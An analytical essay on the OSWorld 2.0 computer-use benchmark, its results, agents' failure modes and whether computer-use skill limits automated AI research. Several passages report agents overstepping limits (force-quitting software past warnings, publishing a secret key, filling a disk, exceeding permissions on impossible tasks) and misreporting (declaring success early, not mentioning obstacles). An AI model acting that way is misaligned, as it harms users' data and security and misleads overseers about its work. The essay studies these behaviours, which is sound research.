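Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. Scoring depends only on the final state, so the agent can meet them in any order. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, but the agent completes a task only by meeting them all. Programs check most of them, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its purpose. The language model's judgements account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score on one task. In a trial on 20 tasks, the model that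 XLANG Lab chose as judge agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints it judged.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and given a talk at Stanford. The agent has to claim the registration fee, flights and accommodation through ExpenseFlow, a copy of Oracle's expense software. The user says the receipts should be in the inbox, the bank account shows the charges, and an earlier claim has the necessary personal details. The travel policy is already open on the screen.

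XLANG Lab describes one agent's attempt. The agent started with the policy, which gives a separate account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference flights. It then went through the inbox. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $461.50 a night, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99, which is the figure the agent needed.

At step 139, the agent opened the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249, it filtered the bank account's transactions by travel and compared the four charges with the receipts. It then wrote a Python script that assembled screenshots into three Word documents as evidence. It filled in five expense lines, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

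The expense claim looked finished but scored only 0.76, and the agent failed the task by OSWorld 2.0's stricter measure. The agent had made small errors in the location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. A human assistant could make the same mistakes, and an accounts department would probably send the form back.

Few of these steps would be hard on their own. But the agent had to remember the account codes from step 9 until it filled in the form almost 300 steps later, along with dates, amounts and identifiers from the inbox, the bank account and the earlier claim. A new email may also force the agent to revise the claim partway through, and the agent should ask the user about inconsistent evidence. This kind of bookkeeping is common in research too, though an AI company could delay this particular task for weeks without slowing its research.

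### Launch results

The table shows the best launch results for five of the seven models that XLANG Lab tested, with a limit of 500 steps. The first three models could send several actions in one step. The last column is the cost per task divided by the completion rate, so it includes the money spent on failures.

| Model | Completion rate (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
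|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | $2.40 | $52 |

On the original OSWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored over 83%. The gap between its two scores on OSWorld 2.0 might suggest that it nearly finished most tasks and fell at the last checkpoint. With *C* as the completion rate and *P* as the partial score, simple arithmetic shows how far it got:

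average score on unfinished tasks = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

For Claude Opus 4.8, this is 43%. Some failures were near misses, like the expense claim, but on average an unfinished task was less than half done.

Completion fell as tasks got longer. XLANG Lab published these figures for four models, not including Claude Opus 4.8:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | MiniMax M3 (%) |
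|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An agent with a true completion rate of 10% on such tasks would still complete none of 17 about one time in six, so the zeros don't prove that the agents can't do them.

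One possible reason for the decline is that small risks add up. Suppose an agent has a chance *e* of making a mistake at each step that would spoil the result, and later notices and repairs a share *d* of these mistakes. Its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is then:

(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

The next table uses an invented mistake rate of 0.5% per step. Its two task lengths are close to the average number of actions per task on the original OSWorld and on OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318.

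| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing 30 steps | Chance of completing 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 20% |
| Half | 93% | 45% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 85% |

An agent that never repaired its mistakes would score roughly the same as the leading models did on the two benchmarks. An agent that repaired nine mistakes in ten would complete about 15% more of the short tasks but four times as many of the long ones.

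However, agents also failed at least three-quarters of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. They should have done far better on these shorter tasks if accumulated mistakes were the main problem. A chain of dependent steps doesn't always sharply lower scores either. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) have an average of 9.2 subgoals that the agent must complete in order, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on them, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

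Some short tasks are hard for agents for reasons other than length. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, which XLANG Lab defines as an average partial score above 70%. Agents work from occasional screenshots, so it can be hard for them to close a moving pop-up or notice that a video looks wrong, which people do quickly. XLANG Lab therefore doubts that the link METR found in software tasks, between how long a task takes people and how often agents succeed, fully applies to computer use.

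### Newer results

Completion rates have risen quickly since the launch. On a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 has a completion rate of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%. Together, these scores imply an average of about 60% on the tasks it didn't finish. Its completion rate is more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.8.

Steel's *OSWorld 2*, which collects scores from several sources, shows why the latest results are hard to compare. The benchmark was released in June and again in August, with different tasks and scoring. Anthropic modified the tasks and scoring when it tested Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI and Google used a subset of tasks that run offline, and Google reported the best of three runs.

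| System | Where the score comes from | Completion rate (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.33 | 77.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified test | 41.7 | 77.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 39.25 | 69.56 |
| Claude Opus 5, another entry | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 31.43 | 68.31 |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.25 | 73.0 |
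| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 27.34 | 62.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline subset | Not listed | 72.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline subset | Not listed | 69.2 |

Partial scores and completion rates can rank systems differently. Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completes far fewer tasks, so a forecaster looking only at partial scores would probably overestimate how much work Sai could do unsupervised.

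Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings and doesn't explain the 13-point gap in completion rate. The higher rate can't come from a single run of all 108 tasks, because 47 completed tasks would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. It does match 43 out of 97 (44.33%), so the run may have left out 11 tasks. If the agent would have failed all 11, its completion rate would be 39.8%. Claude Opus 5 is well ahead of the launch models on either entry, but its lead over Muse Spark 1.3 depends on which entry is right.

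Neither leaderboard includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out in November 2026, so the best agents can probably now do more than these figures show. Still, the figures show that not every leading model could yet do hour-long computer tasks, so for tasks of this length the component claim still gives forecasters a reason to watch the scores.

Agents have also become faster. In simulations for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 and had a lower partial score. Forty minutes is less than half the median human time, but it doesn't include the time someone needs to find and fix the agent's mistakes.

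Allowing more steps helps some agents much more than others. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that raising the limit from 150 to 500 steps increased Claude Opus 4.7's partial score from 20.3% to 49.1%, but GPT-5.5's only from 46.7% to 49.5%. GPT-5.5's completion rate stayed at 13%. It usually stopped long before the limit, so recognizing more accurately when a task was finished would have helped it more than extra steps.

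### Why the agents failed

XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the problems in each run, and people then checked the labels. A run could have several labels. The labels show how often a problem occurred, but not whether it caused the failure.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 (% of runs) | Claude Opus 4.7 (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Final result plausible but not exactly as required | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Stopped or declared success too early | 83.3 | 79.6 |
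| Repeated attempts without making progress | 56.5 | 90.7 |
| Lost sight of the goal or a constraint | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| Misread the screen or could not use it reliably | 20.4 | 46.3 |
| Possible fault in the environment or scoring | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 0.9 | 24.1 |

The purchase-order task shows how agents miss updates. An accountant asks the agent to fill in a form according to rules that a manager posted in the team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager allows an exception for a camera. Later the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message and work out which of its earlier decisions are now wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed a late approval for one purchase.

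Other agents guessed when they should have asked. In the visa task, the applicant needs $18,000, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. A more careful one completed nine questionnaires, stopped before signing, and asked the user for a new certificate. It then noticed that the replacement had the same account number and deposit date as the original and came from a hidden folder with a random name, so it asked again. Some agents can recognise missing evidence, but six tasks are too few to show how reliably they do it.

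Skipping verification was probably the most damaging habit. In the engineering task, the agent wrote code for a support bracket, compared the model with a reference picture and revised it twice. It did not check each measurement against the drawing. The result looked right, and most of the holes were correct, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter. The agent scored 0.35.

Agents also spent little effort on repair. XLANG Lab divided each run into five-step blocks and labelled what the agent was doing in each. Recovering from and repairing mistakes took less than 7% of every model's effort, and about 5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. XLANG Lab expects more self-repair to bring large gains, but it didn't test this. Better checking would have to come first, because an agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't noticed. Extra activity alone doesn't help. *OSWorld-Pro* records cases in which Claude Opus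 5 took more than 50 irrelevant steps despite completing every subgoal.

XLANG Lab's labels only partly support its conclusion that basic control of the screen was not the main problem. Trouble with the screen appeared in nearly half of Claude Opus 4.7's runs and more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. It was much rarer for GPT-5.5, perhaps because that model used the screen less.

The completion rates are probably also somewhat too low. The labels indicate that in about 40% of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the checker's record may not match the agent's work. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly handled the missing money in the visa task but lost points because the checker did not recognise an equivalent form of an answer. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and a single faulty one is enough to make a completed task count as a failure.

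### Code or clicks

XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 centers on operating a graphical interface, but agents still did much of the work with code. For GPT-5.5, 78% of its effort went to code, APIs and files. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort more evenly, with about 37% on such methods and 37% on the graphical interface.

Claude and GPT-5.5 had almost the same partial score, but Claude completed more tasks. One explanation is that GPT-5.5's shortcuts sometimes damaged what the user wanted to keep. In the purchase-order task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. In a presentation task, it produced finished images of an animation when the user needed editable objects.

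However, code may not have been the handicap. With GPT-5.5, Lu and colleagues' terminal agent completed nearly twice as many OSWorld 2.0 tasks as the official screen-based harness. XLANG Lab ran each model only once and warns that it can't separate a model's style from its general ability. Its results show that an agent can meet half of the checkpoints mainly through code, which weakens the test as a measure of screen skill.

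XLANG Lab found that both models also bypassed the interface in ways a user might not want, in 27 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and 45 of Claude Opus 4.7's. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Another published a project's code along with a secret access key. A third had 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. On a research team's shared computer, the harm from any of these actions could outweigh the benefit of completing the task.

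Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark of long professional tasks, lets agents type commands, run code, search the web and call APIs as well as use the graphical interface. XLANG Lab notes that graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. This setup is closer to how a company would probably use a research agent, since the company would have little reason to forbid code. But a high score is weaker evidence that the agent can use a program that has no typed commands.

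Agents' Last Exam also has results for the two models missing from the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboards. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%, so the newest models fail more than half of these long tasks even with a choice of tools.

### Do the same weaknesses limit research agents?

An agent could make the same mistakes in AI research. Suppose it spends two days comparing two ways of training a model, and the instructions require both to use the same amount of compute. On the first evening, a colleague writes in the team chat that some of the test questions were also in the training data. The settings file doesn't say which older model to use for comparison. An agent that forgot the compute requirement, missed the message and guessed which older model to use could reach a worthless conclusion without the report showing it.

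The evidence for such a match is strongest for software work. Ritchie and colleagues' model got better at coding after training on office tasks. They attributed the gain to better work habits, such as checking, though their experiment doesn't prove it. On WeaveBench, far more failures came from stopping early or losing track of the work than from misreading the screen, and the audit by Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern on shorter tasks.

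Some evidence suggests that agents also hide or ignore obstacles outside office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI also tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Failing to mention an obstacle resembles guessing instead of asking, and going beyond what is allowed resembles forcing a way around the interface. Instructions or training seem to reduce both habits, so a count of failures from mid-2026 may not describe later models.

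It is plausible, but not established, that agents would also miss updates while doing research. The usual tests of research ability, such as RE-Bench, keep the problem and the measure of success fixed, so they can't measure whether agents would notice a change in requirements partway through. OSWorld 2.0 has only 10 tasks that test whether agents notice such changes, and none of them stands in for a research project.

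Mistakes could also be easier to catch in research than in office work. A program with a serious fault often crashes, and a bad change to a model may raise its error within minutes, while nothing on an expense form shows that the daily allowance is for the wrong city. An agent with good tests could therefore be more reliable as a research engineer than its OSWorld 2.0 score suggests. But when an experiment gives an attractive result for the wrong reason, there is no crash or rising error, and the agent has to be suspicious enough to look for the fault. The habit of stopping at a plausible result would do the most harm in these cases.

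Some weaknesses have little to do with research. An agent that can't click on a moving pop-up may still design a good experiment. In OSWorld 2.0, the user has already chosen the goal of every task, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would pick a question worth two days of computing.

Three tasks do use the tools of AI research. One includes a copy of Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, and two include a copy of Amazon's cloud console. The component claim depends on graphical interfaces of this kind, but three tasks are too few for a separate score.

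A direct comparison would apply XLANG Lab's labels to the same models' runs on long research projects. If the models that skip checks in office work also skip them in research, the indicator claim would rest on a specific cause as well as a correlation. If research agents mostly fail because they choose uninformative experiments, better performance on OSWorld 2.0 would do little to predict when those agents will improve.

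## Have computer-use and research capability risen together?

If one general ability drives both computer-use and research scores, the two capabilities should rise together. Automation of research should stall while agents are bad at operating software through a screen if research depends heavily on that skill. Computer-use scores now go back more than two years, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research work they hand to agents, which is enough data to check both predictions roughly.

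METR's July 2025 comparison of domains provides a common scale by converting benchmark percentages into time horizons.

### Nine benchmarks on one scale

METR ran no new tests for this comparison. It picked nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take a person and find public scores for many leading systems. Besides OSWorld and the website tasks of WebArena, they included tests of code repair, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For each system, METR then looked for the time horizon that best explained its scores. The model it used amounts to this formula:

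success = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *h* is the system's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for the task. *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer, which matters for multiple-choice tests and is zero for OSWorld. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, a system with a one-hour horizon should complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

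METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope when it had results for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups. For OSWorld it had only overall percentages, which weren't enough to estimate both, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own software tasks. It also divided the human times by 0.7236, the students' success rate, because completion times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. This raised OSWorld's median from 112 seconds to about 155.

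On software and reasoning tests, the best systems had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is consistent with that growth rate, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling.

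Poor clicking may explain part of the gap, since many early failures on OSWorld involved a misplaced click. But agents on WebArena were about as far behind, even though they could work from a text description of the page.

METR tested its shortcut on its own software tasks, where it already knew the answer, and the estimates were usually within 25% and always within a factor of two. The error on OSWorld could be much larger, because nobody knew how steeply success on it falls with task length. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, success falls more steeply than the shortcut assumes, so the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. On some video tests, longer videos were hardly more difficult, and METR concluded that a horizon might not be a suitable measure. It put task-level results for OSWorld and three other tests at the top of its list of future experiments.

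### Software horizons since 2025

METR's software tasks, by contrast, were soon becoming too easy. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

In November, an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new and harder tasks. It found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so growth to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

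The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon is therefore strong evidence that a model can build something well specified but only weak evidence that it can decide what is worth building.

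### How much research AI now does

Company records give more direct evidence of how far research has been automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long agents ran in its research organisation with how long people there worked. Before June 2026, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

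Running time is a poor measure of results, since an agent can spend a day on a useless experiment. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

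By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models.

This fits poorly with the component claim. Watching a training run on a dashboard is a standard example of research work that needs a screen, yet agents did well at it and badly at a job that is mostly text. They may have read the logs through typed commands, or researchers may have given them only the checks that don't need a dashboard. By the autumn, OpenAI had handed a good deal of this work to agents, though they still got one check in five wrong. Its agents had also become good at fixing faults in internal research systems. Several teams that held help sessions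 for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on METR's investigation of Anthropic, for which METR had unusual access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

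Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, quote METR's guess that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the doubling in the pace of progress. By their calculation, this would mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 = 1.74). That estimate is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which some of the same forecasters wrote. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

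Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The public version relies heavily on an index that combines benchmark scores, so it isn't independent of benchmarks either. But the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic both indicate that in mid-2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI research and was probably making it faster.

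### A rough horizon for OSWorld 2.0

METR's formula can also be used to update the computer-use horizon with results from OSWorld 2.0. Neither METR nor XLANG Lab appears to have published a horizon for that benchmark, so the rough estimate here is new. It assumes every task takes a person 96 minutes, the benchmark's approximate median, and keeps METR's assumed slope of 0.6.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks at launch. Its odds of success are 0.206/0.794, or 0.26, with a natural logarithm of −1.35. Dividing by 0.6 gives −2.25, so the horizon is 2.25 halvings below 96 minutes, or about 20 minutes. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5, which completed 44.3%, gives about 74 minutes.

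The original OSWorld provides a partial check on the new estimates. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 both score 83.4% on its corrected edition. At a task length of 155 seconds, that score implies a horizon of about 17 minutes, which is close to the estimate for Opus 4.8 but far below the one for Opus 5. The old tasks are probably too short and easy to show how much better the newer model is.

A comparison with software would ideally use the same models, but METR's page of horizons lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as unmeasured, so the table compares roughly the same periods instead. The first row applies the method to Operator's 38% score on the original OSWorld. The 16 hours in the second row is an inference from METR's May warning about horizons above that length. METR issued the warning when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that this model was near or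 above the limit.

| Period | Estimated computer-use horizon | Best software horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 1.5 minutes (Operator) | About 1 hour | 40 |
| Mid-2026 | 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.8) | About 16 hours | 48 |
| Late 2026 | 74 minutes (Claude Opus 5) | 27 hours | 22 |

The gap may have halved in the second half of 2026, but the ratios are too uncertain to establish that. If the software horizon doubled every 3.6 months to reach 27 hours in November, it was only about 10 hours in June, which gives a ratio of 31. The last row also compares an older model's computer-use score with the newest software result, which probably makes the gap look too wide.

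### How far to trust the ratio

The assumed slope matters most when the score is far from 50%:

| Assumed slope | Claude Opus 4.8 (minutes) | Claude Opus 5 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 57 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 82 |

XLANG Lab's results by task length suggest that the curve doesn't fit very well. Claude Opus 4.7's overall completion rate of 18.2% gives an estimated horizon of 17 minutes. With that horizon, it should complete at least 30% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but it completed 5 of 25, or 20%. Chance could explain the difference with so few tasks, but the launch models' true horizons may be shorter than the formula implies.

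Assuming that every task has the same length affects the estimates less. Dividing the tasks among XLANG Lab's five length groups, with a plausible typical length for each, lowers the two estimates to about 16 and 66 minutes.

Scoring errors have a larger effect, because OSWorld 2.0 counts only tasks completed in full. If a tenth of the recorded failures were actually successes, the estimate would rise from 20 minutes to 33 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 74 to 96 for Claude Opus 5. Using Snorkel AI's other entry for Claude Opus 5, which has a completion rate of 31.4%, would lower that model's estimate to 39 minutes.

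Software horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), focused on the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those estimates as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which alone could turn a ratio of 22 into anything from 10 to 50. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rates are more reliable than the size of the gap.

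Time horizon may not be an evenly spaced scale. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that software tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, an agent with an estimated horizon of 20 minutes might perform almost equally well on tasks of any length between two and 30 minutes. Computer-use agents may also have made their recent gains in this range, where difficulty barely rises, and progress from 30 minutes to five hours could be much slower.

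The choice of research measure matters even more than any of these. METR's software tasks are clean and self-contained, whereas OSWorld 2.0 requires agents to find scattered information and satisfy a long list of conditions. OpenAI's figures for real research work are a closer comparison. If its two-to-four-hour tasks typically take 2.8 hours, a success rate of 46% implies a horizon of about 2.4 hours by the same formula, which is only about twice the estimate for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0.

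A similar contrast leads the writer Ramez Naam to reject forecasts that extend METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he puts the software horizon extrapolated from benchmarks at 26.7 hours in September, at 80% success. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Claude Opus 5's estimated horizon on OSWorld 2.0, converted to 80% success, is 15 minutes.

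His extrapolation looks too high, because METR's measured 27 hours is for 50% success. At 80% it would be about 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's figure. Researchers may have asked agents to do impossible things, which would make the internal horizons too short, or given them only jobs they expected to go well, which would make the horizons too long. Even so, these figures suggest that much of the apparent gap between computer use and research comes from comparing untidy work with tidy tests.

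### What the shared rise supports

Computer use has clearly not stagnated, though METR thought in 2025 that it might. On the estimates above, the computer-use horizon rose from 1.5 to 74 minutes in about a year and a half. That is 5.6 doublings, or one every three to four months, about the same pace as the software horizon. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, scores on OSWorld and RE-Bench also both rose sharply in the same year.

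The indicator claim predicts that computer-use and research capability will rise together, but unrelated scores can also do so simply because newer systems score higher. In METR's comparison, Tesla's self-driving software also improved exponentially, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Its progress would correlate almost perfectly with that of coding agents on a logarithmic scale, but it would be a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

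A proper test would compare a dozen or more models released within a few months of each other to see whether those with longer computer-use horizons also have longer research horizons. No published results appear to allow this.

Computer-use agents lag software agents, which also limits what the correlation can be used to forecast. On these estimates, computer-use agents in late 2026 were about where software agents had been in spring 2025, a lag of roughly a year and a half. In METR's comparison the lag was about two years, so someone who knew only the software trend in 2025 could have made a decent forecast of today's computer-use scores. Forecasting software capability from computer-use scores is much less useful, because by the time computer-use agents can do a task of a given length, coding agents have usually been doing tasks of that length for more than a year.

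A strong version of the component claim, that agents can't take over much of AI research until they are good at using ordinary software, does not fit the evidence. OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in total working time in the summer of 2026, when the best launch result on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6%. METR found the doubled pace at Anthropic only a few months later. Companies evidently found a lot of work that agents could do with little or no skill at using ordinary software. Unreleased models may be better at computer use than the published scores suggest, which would weaken this evidence somewhat.

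The weaker claim, that research can't be fully automated without computer-use skill, hasn't been refuted, because neither company is close enough to full automation to test it. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence against computer use being an obstacle in the near future, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR considered computer use.

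OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If those tasks include working in dashboards and web consoles, time records should show researchers doing this for more of the day while agents write the code. Such screen work was probably never the obstacle to automating research if the time goes to choosing experiments and judging results instead.
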